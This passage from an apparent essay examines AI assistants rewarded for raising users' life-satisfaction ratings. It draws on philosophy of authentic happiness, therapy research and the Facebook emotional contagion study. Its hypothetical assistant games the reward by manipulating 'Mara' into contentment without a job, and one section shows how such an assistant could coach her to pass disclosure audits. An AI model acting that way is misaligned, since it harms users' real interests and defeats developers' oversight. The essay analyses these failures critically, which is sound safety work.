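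Her new contentment could also make her look less hard for a job. In a 2003 paper based on British survey data from the 1990s, the economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed people felt better when more of the people around them were also unemployed. He also found that people whose wellbeing fell most when they lost their jobs were less likely to stay unemployed. The second finding is only a correlation, and people with better prospects may mind unemployment more. But it fits the common idea that minding a situation helps people get out of it. If that is right, the assistant could keep Mara from finding a job without lying to her.

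She could also lose the chance to object to unfair treatment. Suppose her last employer dismissed her after she asked why men in the same role earned more. The assistant tells her, truthfully, that many people have had worse employers and that complaints can take months. She feels less bitter and lets the deadline for a claim pass. She gives up any compensation, and her former colleagues lose someone who might have exposed the unequal pay. Her rating doesn't fall, because she no longer thinks about the dismissal.

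The programme in Andhra Pradesh had the opposite effect. It made women more discontented with conditions that were already bad, which led them to demand clean water. A system rewarded for their satisfaction would have lost points for this, at least until things improved. Mara's assistant would risk the same penalty if it helped her see that her dismissal was unfair.

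## Tests of whether satisfaction is authentic

An assistant that tells Mara only true stories about people worse off than her would pass any check for lies. Developers could instead check whether her contentment is a kind that should count. An authenticity condition is a requirement, such as being informed or autonomous, that a person's satisfaction must meet to count as evidence of their wellbeing or as part of it. In his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, the philosopher Wayne Sumner bases a theory of welfare on these two conditions. He holds that a life goes well for a person when they are authentically happy with it.

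### Sumner's two conditions

Sumner uses "happiness" mainly to mean life satisfaction. Hawkins (2008) explains in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that this combines a judgement that life meets the person's standards with a feeling of fulfilment. Ignorance or pressure can produce both, so Sumner requires the satisfaction to be informed and autonomous.

The case of the deceived businessman motivates the first requirement. In Petersen's (2008) version, from *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, a man reaches the end of his life believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is sound. In fact, his wife has cheated on him, his children are nice to him so they can borrow the car, and his neighbours want his donations. His business partner has been embezzling, and the company will soon go bankrupt. Hedonism implies that his life has gone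 better than most. Sumner finds that unconvincing, because the man was endorsing a life he didn't have.

Nobody knows everything about their own life, so Sumner needs a measure of enough information. His answer is that a person knows enough when learning more would not change their verdict. Only the parts of life that clearly matter to the person are relevant. If J(i) is Mara's rating when she has information i, her rating is informed when

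J(i + x) = J(i)

for any further true information x. Read literally, this is too strict, since almost anyone's rating would move if they heard only the worst facts about their life. A workable version would add all the relevant facts together, good and bad.

Sumner leaves the verdict to the person. On learning the truth, the businessman might call his happy years a farce, or he might say that he was cheated but his life was great anyway. Sumner thinks neither answer would be a mistake. *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* (Tupa, 2010) quotes him rejecting a stricter requirement because it would dictate to people how much their ignorance should matter to them. So if Mara learned that her old colleagues never ask after her, her original rating of 7 would count as informed if she kept it and uninformed if she lowered it to 5.

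The second requirement covers people who may know their circumstances well. Sumner takes his examples from Sen, including the hopeless beggar, the dominated housewife and the "hardened unemployed". He suspects that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards, as in many cases of adaptive preference. He objects that they never had the chance to form their own values, whether or not the values they hold are mistaken.

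Sumner doesn't commit to a theory of autonomy, but Hawkins reports that he finds John Christman's the most promising. Christman asks whether a person would have resisted acquiring a value if she had paid attention to the process and been able to reflect on it. Suppose that in April Mara could have watched a recording of her next two months of conversations. If she would have objected to how the conversations changed her standards, her contentment in June isn't autonomous.

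### False beliefs that cause misery

Petersen doubts that the businessman's case supports the information requirement. Readers may find it hard to imagine that he never finds out, and so picture how miserable he would be if he did. They may also assume that he would want to know. Petersen guesses that fewer people would deny that his life went well if he had preferred not to risk his happiness by learning more.

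Petersen's own counterexample concerns unhappiness. A stranger points a gun at your head, says he will kill you at the count of ten, and starts counting. At ten he walks away. The gun was a toy, and if you had known, you would have run. Because your terror depended on a false belief, Sumner's theory seems to imply that you weren't badly off while the stranger counted. Petersen finds this unconvincing, since these were some of the worst moments of your life.

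Sumner could reply that almost anyone who learned about the toy would still call those seconds terrible, so their informed judgment would match their original one. But then a victim who never found out would never know whether the experience had been bad for them, which is not much better. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that the conditions may be plausible for wellbeing but are implausible for ill-being. A defender could therefore apply them only to satisfaction and accept a theory that treats good and bad differently.

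That difference makes sense for developers. If Mara wrongly believed that her old colleagues despised her, nobody should discard her low rating as uninformed. Her high ratings are worth checking because training rewards the assistant for inflating them.

Petersen also asks which later assessment is authoritative. Say Mara is content in spring because of the false story about her colleagues. In summer she learns the truth and decides that her spring was worthless. By winter she has learned nothing more, but she cares less about old colleagues and decides that her spring was good. Both verdicts are informed and autonomous, and Sumner doesn't explicitly say which one counts. On one reading Petersen offers, the latest verdict always counts, so how well the spring went can keep changing. He treats this as a gap in the theory, not a reason to abandon it. Developers would again have to choose between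 earlier and later selves, and choosing the latest would favor an assistant that was still talking to Mara in winter, because it could influence her verdict.

In another of Petersen's cases, you have time to visit only one of two dying patients. The first would be very happy to see you, but only because he would wrongly assume you like him. The second knows you come for the sake of your conscience, and would enjoy the visit a little. Sumner also believes that welfare is all that matters morally. Together with the information requirement, this implies that the first patient's delight gives you no reason to visit him.

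A natural fix is to count inauthentic happiness, but give it less weight than authentic happiness. Petersen points out that the authenticity conditions would then no longer be strictly necessary for wellbeing. In the earlier example, lowering Mara's expectations scored twice as high as helping her find a job, so discounting that score by more than half would put job help ahead, though the assistant would still have a reason to do both.

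### Satisfaction that passes too easily

Hawkins makes the opposite objection, that Sumner's conditions count too much satisfaction as authentic. She imagines a woman whose loving parents teach her that women should serve their husbands. They forbid her to talk to neighbours who disagree, and send her to a school that severely punishes girls for thinking independently. As a wife she eats less than she needs and is usually exhausted and lonely.

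She quite possibly would not have resisted this education even if she had reflected on it. She trusted her parents, and nobody had taught her to be suspicious of one-sided teaching. Learning how other women live might not change her mind either, because she would think those lives wrong for a woman. She could therefore pass both of Sumner's tests, yet Hawkins thinks she would still be a poor judge of what is good for her.

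Learning where a value came from sometimes weakens a person's commitment to it. Hawkins describes Shakuntala, a widow in the 2005 film *Water*, who lives by rules that confine Hindu widows to poverty. A young man tells her that people invented the rules to spare families the cost of feeding widows. She is shocked, and by the end of the film she asks him to help a seven-year-old widow escape. Unlike Shakuntala, the young wife would not be troubled by a comparable discovery.

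Low self-worth is a harder problem. In Hawkins's retelling of the novel *The Shipping News*, the hero, Quoyle, is a shy, awkward boy who is unusually sensitive to rejection. His parents admire good-looking, assertive people. He adopts their standard to win their approval, fails to meet it, and concludes that he deserves very little. Nobody indoctrinated him, and his sensitivity is part of who he is, so his low opinion of himself looks authentic. Correcting his beliefs about his talents might not help, because feelings of worthlessness often outlast the beliefs that caused them. Mara could similarly rate her life 7 after months of rejected applications because she thinks someone like her can't expect anything better.

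Sumner could add a requirement of healthy self-esteem. But Hawkins asks how much self-esteem is enough, and suspects that we judge this by the choices people make. We would then already need to know which choices are good for them, which is the kind of objective standard Sumner wanted to avoid.

A subjectivist might suspect that Hawkins simply disapproves of subservience. Hawkins answers that the wife herself would appreciate a healthier, more pleasant life if she were living it and held values that suited it. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle Mara's case. The Mara who is content without work also appreciates her life, so we would still need a reason to prefer one Mara's perspective to the other's.

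Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's account of authenticity commits him to an extreme form of subjectivism. According to Tupa, Sumner's own arguments support a slightly but significantly different theory from the one he defends, which has several counter-intuitive implications. Neera Badhwar, in *Happiness: From Subjectivity to Objectivity*, objects that "paradigmatically inauthentic people" can count as authentic under Sumner's conditions. She openly accepts an objective standard and defines authenticity by a person's attitudes in the important areas of their life. Her definition would give developers firmer grounds for doubting Mara's contentment, but they would have to defend their view of which attitudes are right.

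### Raising wellbeing by judging more favourably

Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, argues against the idea behind all life-satisfaction theories, that people have the final say on what makes their lives go well. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, which you aren't. Only your opinion has changed, but on a life-satisfaction theory your wellbeing has dropped from the maximum to the minimum.

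Plant argues that, if such a theory were true, people could reach the highest possible wellbeing just by changing how they judge their lives, without a better job or anyone to love. He considers this absurd and takes it as a reason to reject the theory. In a working-paper version, *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?* (2023), he asks why policymakers shouldn't leave people's life conditions alone and "encourage them to take a rosier view", which is what Mara's assistant does.

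One reply is that people don't change their standards on a whim. Plant answers that a theory of wellbeing has to be right in principle, and that if this one were true, people would be missing an easy route to a better life. He also thinks Sumner's conditions don't help, because they restrict how people reach a verdict but not what they base it on. A well-informed person who hasn't been manipulated could still decide that their life is going well because Paris is the capital of France.

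A defender could also require sincerity, so that wishing something mattered would not be enough. Plant replies that someone might sincerely hold the view about Paris. Requiring sincerity would also make people's wellbeing depend on beliefs they would like to lose, such as the view of homosexuality that a gay man grew up with and cannot shake off.

Even so, Plant's example is absurd because the change is so easy, and requiring sincerity makes it much harder. Few people can sincerely stop wanting a job just by deciding to. But an assistant that talks to Mara every day might gradually bring about a change she couldn't make by herself, and she would be sincere afterwards. The requirement therefore protects the theory against whims much better than against persuasion. Hedonism, the theory Plant finds most sympathetic, has the same weakness. He notes that wishing to be happy doesn't make people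 happy, but an assistant that really cheered Mara up would raise her wellbeing as a hedonist understands it.

Plant also objects that babies and most animals can't judge their lives as a whole, so on this view nothing could be good or bad for them. Sumner allows that, in their case, being able to enjoy and suffer is enough. Plant thinks this abandons the idea that each individual's own judgement is what counts.

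Plant thinks life-satisfaction theories get the order wrong. In his view, people should judge that their lives are going well because they are. Making that judgment doesn't make it true, just as believing you are tall doesn't make you taller. He still considers satisfaction surveys useful because ratings are evidence about how a life is going. Developers who agree with him can still use the authenticity conditions more modestly, to spot ratings that are no longer good evidence.

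### Explanations that have to stay hidden

Colburn's account of the fox suggests that developers could ask users whether they could know the real reason for a preference and still have it. He reaches this criterion by rejecting several simpler ones.

One possible test is that authentic preferences have no outside cause. Practically every preference would fail it, since even a love of Handel begins with sound waves reaching the ear. Another is that no other person caused the preference. Under this test, your love of Handel would be inauthentic if a friend had lent you a recording to get you hooked, while an addiction you acquired without anyone's help would be authentic. Asking whether a preference was formed consciously works no better here than it did for adaptive preferences, since someone can wake up wanting to climb Ben Nevis, with no idea why, and be better off for climbing it. Colburn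 also considers whether authentic preferences are those that belong to the true self. He finds this circular if those preferences make up the true self, and reliant on substantial metaphysical assumptions if they don't.

On his own account, a preference is inauthentic when it has a covert explanation, which means that three things are true:

- Some set of facts, together with general laws such as those of psychology, explains why the person has the preference.
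- The person doesn't believe all of those facts.
- The person could not come to believe them while they remained the explanation.

The last clause separates a hidden explanation from one that a person happens not to know. The would-be climber may have forgotten seeing a photograph of Ben Nevis, and being reminded of it needn't put them off. Colburn also limits the test to particular facts about the preference, so Mara's contentment would not be inauthentic just because she lost it on hearing that people's expectations generally adapt.

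He illustrates the idea with a story about a New Jersey cinema that flashed adverts for ice cream on the screen too fast for anyone to notice. The marketing researcher behind the story later admitted to faking the evidence, but it still works as an example. A viewer who learns about the adverts might stop wanting ice cream. She might instead find that she has good reasons of her own to want it, in which case the adverts probably weren't the real explanation. Or the desire might stay although she now disowns it, as a smoker disowns a craving.

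That last reaction may not show up in a wellbeing rating. Mara might hear what the assistant did, find that she still doesn't mind being out of work, and wish that she did. Her rating could stay at 7, so developers would also have to ask her whether she wants to keep her new standard.

One objection to Colburn's criterion is that he designed it to give the answers he already wanted. He replies that it rests on the idea that makes people care about authenticity, which is that a person's own view of her life has special authority. That authority is undermined when the reasons she gives aren't the ones that move her. Another objection is that covert explanations are rare outside science fiction. Colburn replies that ordinary advertising may work in a similar way, and that adaptive preferences may help to keep inequalities of sex, race and class in place.

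Colburn accepts that stupid and malicious preferences can be authentic, and adds that this doesn't oblige anyone to let people act on malicious ones. He also concedes that Christman's test, which looks at a preference's history, may give the same results as his own. But he objects that Christman doesn't explain why the history matters. Colburn thinks it matters because it can leave people ignorant of their own reasons.

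Hawkins's example of the obedient wife remains a problem for him, because she could know exactly how her parents brought her up and still think they were right.

### Three tests for Mara's contentment

These philosophers were not writing about chatbots, but their conditions suggest three practical tests. In each, somebody other than the assistant would ask Mara to rate her life again:

- **Disclosure:** after telling her what the assistant did and why, including that it earned a reward when her rating rose.
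- **Missing facts:** after telling her the relevant things the assistant left out, both encouraging and discouraging.
- **Time away:** after, say, a month without the assistant.

The result is easiest to read as the share of the original rise that survives. If Mara's rating went from 4 to 7 and then fell to 5 after disclosure, the share is

(5 − 4) / (7 − 4) = 1/3

Developers would then credit the assistant with 1 point instead of 3. They would also need a comparison group that received a neutral message, since ratings change over time anyway. They should ask again a week later, because someone who has just learned that an app was trying to influence her feelings may be angry enough to lower all her ratings.

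The table applies the tests to five ways an assistant might raise Mara's rating. The entries are what we would expect from the theories, not results from a trial.

| What the assistant does | Disclosure | Missing facts | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies that her old colleagues ask after her | Falls | Falls | May hold, since she still believes it |
| Gives selective good news: firms in her field are hiring, but most want a qualification she lacks | Probably falls | Falls if she cares about working in that field | Holds until she hears the rest |
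| Lowers her comparisons with true stories about people worse off | Falls if she feels tricked, holds if she thinks the comparison fair | May fall if she hears about people like her who found work | May hold, or fade when she next sees her sister |
| Reframes her situation after she openly asks for help in worrying less | Holds | Holds if she knew the relevant facts when she asked | Holds if she can do it without the assistant |
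| Helps her find a good job | Holds | Holds, unless the job has drawbacks she didn't know about | Holds |

Disclosure and supplying missing facts are good ways to expose the lie. Time away does little, because a false belief can last for years without the assistant reinforcing it. Time away is better at revealing a temporary lift in mood or a habit of giving higher ratings to please the assistant. But it can also count against an assistant that does real good. If Mara's rating dropped because she missed having someone to talk to, that might only show that the conversations were valuable.

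The row on lowered comparisons is the least certain. Every test depends on what Mara thinks when she looks back, and she may sincerely decide that comparing herself with a doctor was silly. Sumner and Colburn would then probably have to accept her contentment as authentic. Hawkins could still ask whether Mara had come to think she deserved no better, which none of the three tests would reveal.

Requiring ratings to pass all three tests would also reject some that reflect real improvements. If each test wrongly failed 10 per cent of these ratings, and the errors were independent, an assistant that really helped people would lose credit for about 27 per cent of them (1 − 0.9³).

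### Training an assistant to pass

The tests are most informative about an assistant that nobody has trained to pass them. Suppose developers reward the assistant for Mara's rating after she has spent a month without using it. Flattery raises her rating by 1.5 points at first, but the effect disappears within the month. Lowering her standards of comparison raises it by only 1 point, but 0.8 of that remains after the month. By rewarding this later rating instead of her immediate one, developers would train the assistant to lower her standards rather than flatter her, replacing a shallow influence with a lasting one.

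Rewarding the rating Mara gives after disclosure has a similar weakness. Over the spring, the assistant could mention that people sometimes blame an app for conclusions they reached themselves, and praise her for thinking independently. It could teach her arguments for lower expectations until she repeated them as her own. She would then have an answer ready when the disclosure came. She would resemble Alice, who approved of how her assistant had influenced her, and a developer couldn't easily tell Mara from someone who had thought the matter through.

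People more easily accept an influence on them when they trust its source. The obedient wife did not resist her upbringing because she trusted the people who raised her, and Mara might forgive an assistant that had kept her company through a bad year. Even if the assistant had earned her trust honestly, that trust could make her more lenient when she reviewed what it had done.

Developers can make the review harder to influence by having someone with no stake in the result choose the missing facts and write the disclosure. Mara could discuss those facts with a friend instead of the assistant. But she would still judge them by the standards she had by then, including any the assistant had given her.

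A stronger precaution is to keep the tests out of the reward and use them only to audit a finished system, as Anderson and colleagues propose for wellbeing questionnaires. The assistant would then get no direct feedback on what holds up under review. Some selection pressure would remain if developers trained ten versions and released the one with the best audit, since that version might only be the best at producing contentment that persists after it is explained.

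## Therapy, acceptance and other changes of feeling that may improve a life

People pay therapists to change how they feel about their lives, doctors prescribe drugs for the same purpose, and philosophers have recommended such changes for more than two thousand years. Hardly anyone calls this wireheading. If changing how people feel makes their lives better, Mara's assistant might make hers better by leaving her content without a job or friends. There may then be no sharp line between inducing contentment and improving a life. Four arguments support this view, and each has a different weakness.

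### Relief from suffering

Cognitive therapy works directly on judgement. A depressed person who thinks "nobody will ever hire me" writes the thought down, works with the therapist to find evidence for and against it, and may test it by applying for three jobs. Antidepressants change feelings without giving the patient reasons to feel differently. Grief support cannot undo a death. All three aim to reduce suffering by acting on feeling or judgement, and they can succeed while the person's outward circumstances stay the same. Suffering is bad for people on almost any theory of wellbeing, not only hedonism, so a change of feeling can be an improvement by itself.

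Critics of Mara's assistant can accept most of this, since the sixth premise allows that her contentment may be a partial improvement. They can also point out that depression is one of a person's life conditions, since it disturbs sleep, appetite and concentration. Successful treatment would then not be induced contentment, because it changes the person's life as well as their rating of it.

That reply doesn't cover ordinary grief, which isn't an illness. But relief can be good for someone and still be a poor substitute for something else. A person with a broken leg needs both a painkiller and a cast. If a hospital's income depended only on patients' pain scores, it would have little reason to provide the cast, and Mara's assistant has the same kind of incentive.

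Cognitive therapy also tests beliefs against evidence, which the assistant doesn't do. If Mara says that her savings will run out in six weeks, and her bank statement supports this, a competent therapist won't try to talk her out of the belief and will probably ask what she plans to do about the rent.

### Stoicism and acceptance

Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who was born into slavery and taught around 100 AD, held that people are upset by their judgements about events and not by the events themselves. His handbook begins by separating what is up to us, such as our opinions and desires, from what isn't, such as our property and reputation. Someone who wants only what is up to them can't be disappointed. He went as far as advising parents to remind themselves, when they kiss their child, that they are kissing a mortal, so that they will not be distraught if the child dies.

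By this standard, an assistant that taught Mara not to care about careers might be teaching her wisdom. This holds even if she could still find work, because Epictetus would say that applying for a job is up to her, but whether she gets it is not.

He would have other complaints about the assistant, though. Stoics wanted their judgements to be true and expected people to keep doing their duty as parents, neighbours and citizens. Their students also knew what they were practising and why, as in Elster's character planning. Mara isn't knowingly practising anything when her assistant keeps changing the subject from work to cooking.

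Reappraisal, a modern relative of the Stoic method, means thinking about a situation differently in order to feel differently about it. *Psychological Resilience*, a review of research on coping with adversity, reports that people who reappraise tend to cope better with troubles they can do little about. But when people could do something about their troubles, several studies found no such link, or found that those who reappraised coped worse. The review suggests that feeling less bad may make people less motivated to fix the problem.

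Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, looked for this trade-off in six samples totalling 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton. In the first two samples, people who had used reappraisal more to manage their feelings about the result took less political action, such as protesting, donating or volunteering. In the next two, participants watched news footage about Donald Trump. Those who reappraised as they watched felt less negative emotion, which was linked to weaker intentions to act. In the last two, the researchers assigned some participants to reappraise. These participants also felt less negative emotion, which was again linked to weaker intentions to act.

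The experiments support only this indirect route. They show that an instruction to reappraise reduced negative emotion, and that people with less negative emotion planned to do less, but not that the instruction kept anyone from acting. Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar (2026), in *Political Is Personal*, found a similar pattern when they surveyed 1,188 people five times around the 2024 election. People who managed their emotions successfully had better wellbeing and weaker intentions to act. Job-hunting also differs from politics because Mara's applications matter a great deal to whether she finds work, while one protester rarely changes a government, so becoming calmer could harm her more.

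Acceptance and commitment therapy, which the psychologist Steven Hayes and colleagues began developing in the 1980s, tries to avoid the trade-off. Clients practise noticing a painful thought without disputing it or acting on it. They then do what matters to them while the pain is still there. Mara might ring a former colleague while feeling ashamed of being out of work. If she felt no better that evening, a mood rating would show no improvement, but her therapist would still count the call as progress.

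Ford has recommended something similar to people who find politics stressful. The University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress* describes it as staying in touch with an emotion instead of immediately trying to get rid of it. The researchers say this tends to go with better mental health and doesn't make people less likely to act. If that holds more widely, rewarding an AI for making people feel better could easily fail to encourage the kind of acceptance most likely to improve their lives.

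### Whether feeling better leads to living better

The third argument is that contentment can lead to better life conditions. Someone who feels better has more energy, is better company and does better in interviews, so an assistant that cheers Mara up may also be improving her life conditions, though more slowly.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Benefits of Frequent Positive Affect* (Lyubomirsky, King and Diener, 2005), which combines results from 225 papers covering more than 275,000 people. "Positive affect" means pleasant moods and emotions, and the paper defines happy people as those who have them often, however mild they are. Some of the studies measured happiness first and the outcome a day to several decades later. The table gives the average correlations from these studies. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

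| Later outcome | Results combined | Average r, counting each result equally | Average r, weighted by sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 11 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Relationships | 8 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Health | 26 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

To illustrate these correlations, suppose that half of a group are happy, and that half of the whole group later do well at work. A correlation of 0.24 would mean that 62 per cent of the happy half do well, compared with 38 per cent of the others. With a correlation of 0.05, the figures would be 52.5 and 47.5 per cent.

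The two averages for work differ so much because small and large studies measured different things. In studies of about 40 to 60 employees, happier people later got better evaluations from their supervisors, with correlations of up to 0.47, though supervisors may simply like cheerful staff. The largest study followed 7,882 people for 19 years and found a correlation of 0.03 between cheerfulness and later income, after adjusting for other factors. The result closest to Mara's situation is from a Russian survey of nearly 4,500 people, in which happiness was almost unrelated to unemployment five years later (−0.02). But in a study of 99 people, those with more positive emotion got more second interviews over the next three months (0.35).

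The evidence is stronger for relationships. In one study of 1,761 people, happiness correlated at 0.20 with marital status at least four years later. But earlier circumstances can make people both happy now and successful later, and Lyubomirsky and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies did not rule this out. Many also relied on self-reports, and someone in a good mood may rate their marriage, health and everything else more highly.

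Laboratory experiments avoid the first problem because the researchers create the mood, for example with a small gift or a funny film. In these experiments, good mood had an average correlation of 0.51 with being sociable and active and 0.43 with helping others. So there is decent evidence that an evening of pleasant conversation could make Mara more likely to ring a friend, at least that evening. The effects on reasoning were mixed. In two studies, people in a good mood were less affected by whether an argument was strong or weak, which would matter if the assistant cheered Mara up and then told her that careers are overrated. But in another study, people who had just had a positive experience were more willing to hear about their own weaknesses.

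In 2005, Lyubomirsky and colleagues knew of no experiment that had raised people's happiness for a long period and then checked how their lives went. Kushlev, Heintzelman and colleagues ran one with 155 adults, reported in *Does Happiness Improve Health?* (2020). A three-month programme of positive psychology exercises improved participants' reports of how many days they had felt healthy or sick in the previous month. Among 100 of them, those whose wellbeing rose more during the programme later reported fewer sick days. *Scaling a Brief Digital Well-Being Intervention (the Big Joy Project)* puts the programme's effect on wellbeing at 0.30 standard deviations compared with a waiting list. The programme took 36 to 48 hours of sessions.

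The trial is better evidence than the correlations, but a course that long also teaches people new habits, which could have improved their health directly rather than by making them happier. Participants who felt more cheerful may also have been slower to call themselves sick. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Can Happiness Make Us Healthier?* says future trials should measure objective signs of sickness, such as body temperature.

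Other tests are less favourable. In *Happy Family Kitchen II*, a randomised trial of a family programme in Hong Kong, participants were slightly happier after 12 weeks than a control group, but their mental and physical quality of life was no better. *Occupational Stress* cites a synthesis of 30 studies by the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, in which happiness predicted a longer life among healthy people but not among those already ill.

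Even if the effects were large, feeling better would still be different from having a better life. Anyone who says that feeling better causes a better life has already distinguished the two, and we can ask them to show that the person's life did improve. If Mara's assistant cheers her up and she then makes friends, her life conditions have improved and nobody needs to call the result induced contentment. If she still sees nobody after six months, the argument has failed in her case.

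Lyubomirsky and colleagues explain their findings by proposing that a good mood signals that life is going well and resources are adequate, which frees people to pursue new goals. This is also a reason for caution, because an assistant can produce the mood when the signal is wrong, as it would be if Mara's rent were overdue. Bad feelings can carry useful information too. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, found that people's numerical ratings of their feelings predict "get-me-out-of-here actions". This result is a correlation, but like Clark's data on unemployment, it fits the idea that minding a bad situation helps people to leave it.

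### Conversations without a neutral setting

The fourth argument is that any conversation would influence Mara's judgement. Critics who say the assistant does so improperly suggest that some other conversation would not. If the assistant asks how the job search is going, work seems more important to her that evening, and if it asks about her cooking, work seems less important. Even silence would have some effect, and a friend or a therapist would influence her too. Anderson and colleagues want users to choose how far an assistant challenges them, but concede that defaults, labels and interface wording can still steer that choice.

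An influence can still be improper when there is no neutral one to compare it with. Every map distorts something, but a map that puts Lyon in Spain is wrong. Developers can compare two replies and ask which would leave Mara with a truer picture of her situation. Anderson and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they separate supporting a person from endorsing what the person believes. After a rejection, "That sounds exhausting" and "you're right, nobody is going to hire you" may both comfort Mara, but with the second the AI also endorses a prediction that could stop her applying.

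The argument is a stronger objection to the technical remedies that measure changes in Mara's preferences or standards from a baseline. Developers have to choose that baseline, and their choice will partly reflect their idea of a normal life for Mara.

### Why a vague line can still separate clear cases

A conversation could have a hundred versions, each differing from the one before by a single sentence. In the first, a therapist helps a depressed man see that his friends haven't abandoned him. In the last, an app uses flattery to keep a man from noticing that his friends have abandoned him. No single sentence marks the point where help becomes manipulation, so someone might conclude that the first and last versions don't really differ.

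The same reasoning would prove that nobody is bald, because losing one hair never makes someone bald. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but we can still correctly say whether most people are bald. The boundary between making people feel content and improving their lives can be vague in the same way, and none of the four arguments against a sharp boundary rules this out.

A vague line between help and manipulation causes trouble once it is used in training. A person judging conversations will occasionally meet borderline cases. But if developers reward contentment and penalise only clear manipulation, training will favour whatever raises the contentment rating most without being clearly manipulative, and borderline cases may become common. Developers could reduce this pressure by not rewarding increases in contentment in borderline cases, but some real help would then go unrewarded too.

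Four features are the most useful for sorting the cases. The table shows them for this section's examples and for an assistant that keeps steering Mara away from the subject of work when she has good reason to worry about it.

| | Earlier judgement | Person sought the change | Means open to view | Able to act on real problems afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy for depression | Often distorted | Yes | Yes | Usually more |
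| Antidepressants | Often distorted | Usually | Yes, though a pill gives no reasons | Usually more |
| Grief support | Accurate | Yes | Yes | Usually more |
| Stoic practice | Distorted, according to Stoics | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the person stops wanting |
| Steering Mara away from the subject of work | Accurate | No | No | Probably less |

None of the features is enough alone. Grieving people are right that their loss is terrible, but a change of feeling can still be good for them. Seeking the change matters because it makes the goal the person's own. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that users have authorised to bring their actions into line with their deeper goals from goals that someone else sets for them. But a gambler might ask an assistant to help him stop worrying about his debts, and a severely depressed person might not ask for help at all.

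Openness about an influence helps people refuse or correct it. When an assistant pushes back, Anderson and colleagues want it to give a brief reason, tied to the user's goals or to evidence, and to let the user overrule it. An assistant could also give reasons when it reassures someone. Mara's assistant might tell her that it changed the subject because she seemed upset, and ask whether she would rather keep talking about work. That isn't enough either, since she could agree to the change of subject every night and never deal with the rent.

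The fourth feature, whether the person can still act on real problems, is probably the most useful for developers, because it depends less on a theory of wellbeing than the others do and other people can partly observe it. It matters most when something can be done. Someone dying of an untreatable illness may have no use for motivation, and a soothing conversation could be the best thing anyone can offer.

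### Two Maras with the same score

Many hard cases are hard because a fact is missing, not because the boundary is vague. Suppose two women, both called Mara, rate their lives 4 and tell the assistant that they have no job, nobody wants to see them and everything is falling apart.

The first Mara is depressed. She has savings for a year, an interview next week and four unanswered messages from friends who want to meet her. If she weren't depressed, she would rate the same life 7. The second Mara isn't depressed, but her savings will last six weeks, no employer has replied since spring, and she has no messages. She would still rate her life 4 after thinking carefully about all the facts.

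The assistant tells each of them that things are not as bad as they feel, that people care about her more than she thinks, and that she doesn't have to solve anything tonight. Both ratings rise to 7.

| | First Mara | Second Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before | 4 | 4 |
| Rating after | 7 | 7 |
| Reward | 3 | 3 |
| Rating she would give with a clear view of her life | 7 | 4 |
| Error before | 3 too low | None |
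| Error after | None | 3 too high |

The words and the reward are the same in both cases, but the words remove an error in the first and create one in the second. The first Mara might then answer her messages and go to the interview, while the second might put off calling her landlord until she has missed a payment. Someone reading the ratings could not tell the two women apart without also knowing about the bank balance, the messages and the depression.

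Depression is not a reliable sign that a low rating is wrong, either. Some experiments suggested that mildly depressed people judge how much control they have over events more accurately than other people do, an idea known as depressive realism. Lyubomirsky and colleagues report that about as many studies contradict this as support it. In one study, students made predictions about their own lives over the coming semester, and the depressed students were less accurate and more overconfident than the others. So a developer who knew only that a user was depressed could not tell how much to correct her rating.

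The assistant could simply ask about the money and the messages, but its reward discourages that. Suppose that half of all users who write such a message are like the first Mara and half are like the second. Soothing everyone earns 3 points per user. If the assistant asked first, it could soothe the first group and help the second look for work, which was worth 0.5 points in the earlier example. Its average would then be

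(3 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.75

Even if the questions themselves upset nobody, finding out who needs what would cost the assistant more than a third of its reward.

Real users will often resemble both women. Losing a job can bring on depression, and depressed people can also fall behind with the rent. A third Mara might rate her life 2 when she would rate it 4 if she saw it clearly. Comforting words that raised her rating from 2 to 4 would correct her judgement, but further comfort that raised it from 4 to 7 would hide a real problem from her. The assistant would earn 2 points for the first change and 3 for the second.

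## The Facebook emotional contagion experiment

The case against Mara's assistant assumes that software can change people's moods, or at least how they express them. In the best-known test of this, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from users' feeds for a week in January 2012 and counted the emotional words in what those users wrote. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) concluded that people can catch emotions from their friends' posts without any direct interaction.

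### What Facebook withheld and what it counted

Facebook's News Feed uses a ranking algorithm to select which of their friends' posts people see. The researchers altered this selection for 689,003 people who used the site in English. They labelled posts with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that checks words against lists. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one positive word and as negative if it contained at least one negative word, so it could be both. Positive words appeared in 46.8 per cent of posts and negative words in 22.4 per cent.

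One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time someone in the first group opened the feed, each positive post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the user. The omitted posts stayed on the friends' own pages and might appear the next time the user opened the feed. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. For example, someone who lost 10 per cent of their positive posts lost about 4.7 per cent of their whole feed, so the matching controls lost about 4.7 per cent of posts of any kind.

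About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update that week, and together they wrote more than 122 million words. The researchers calculated the percentages of each person's words that were positive and negative, then compared each group with its controls. They gave more weight to people who had a higher chance of losing posts. The table shows the results converted to words per thousand.

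| Posts withheld | Positive words per 1,000 | Negative words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.0 fewer | 0.4 more |
| Negative | 0.6 more | 0.7 fewer |

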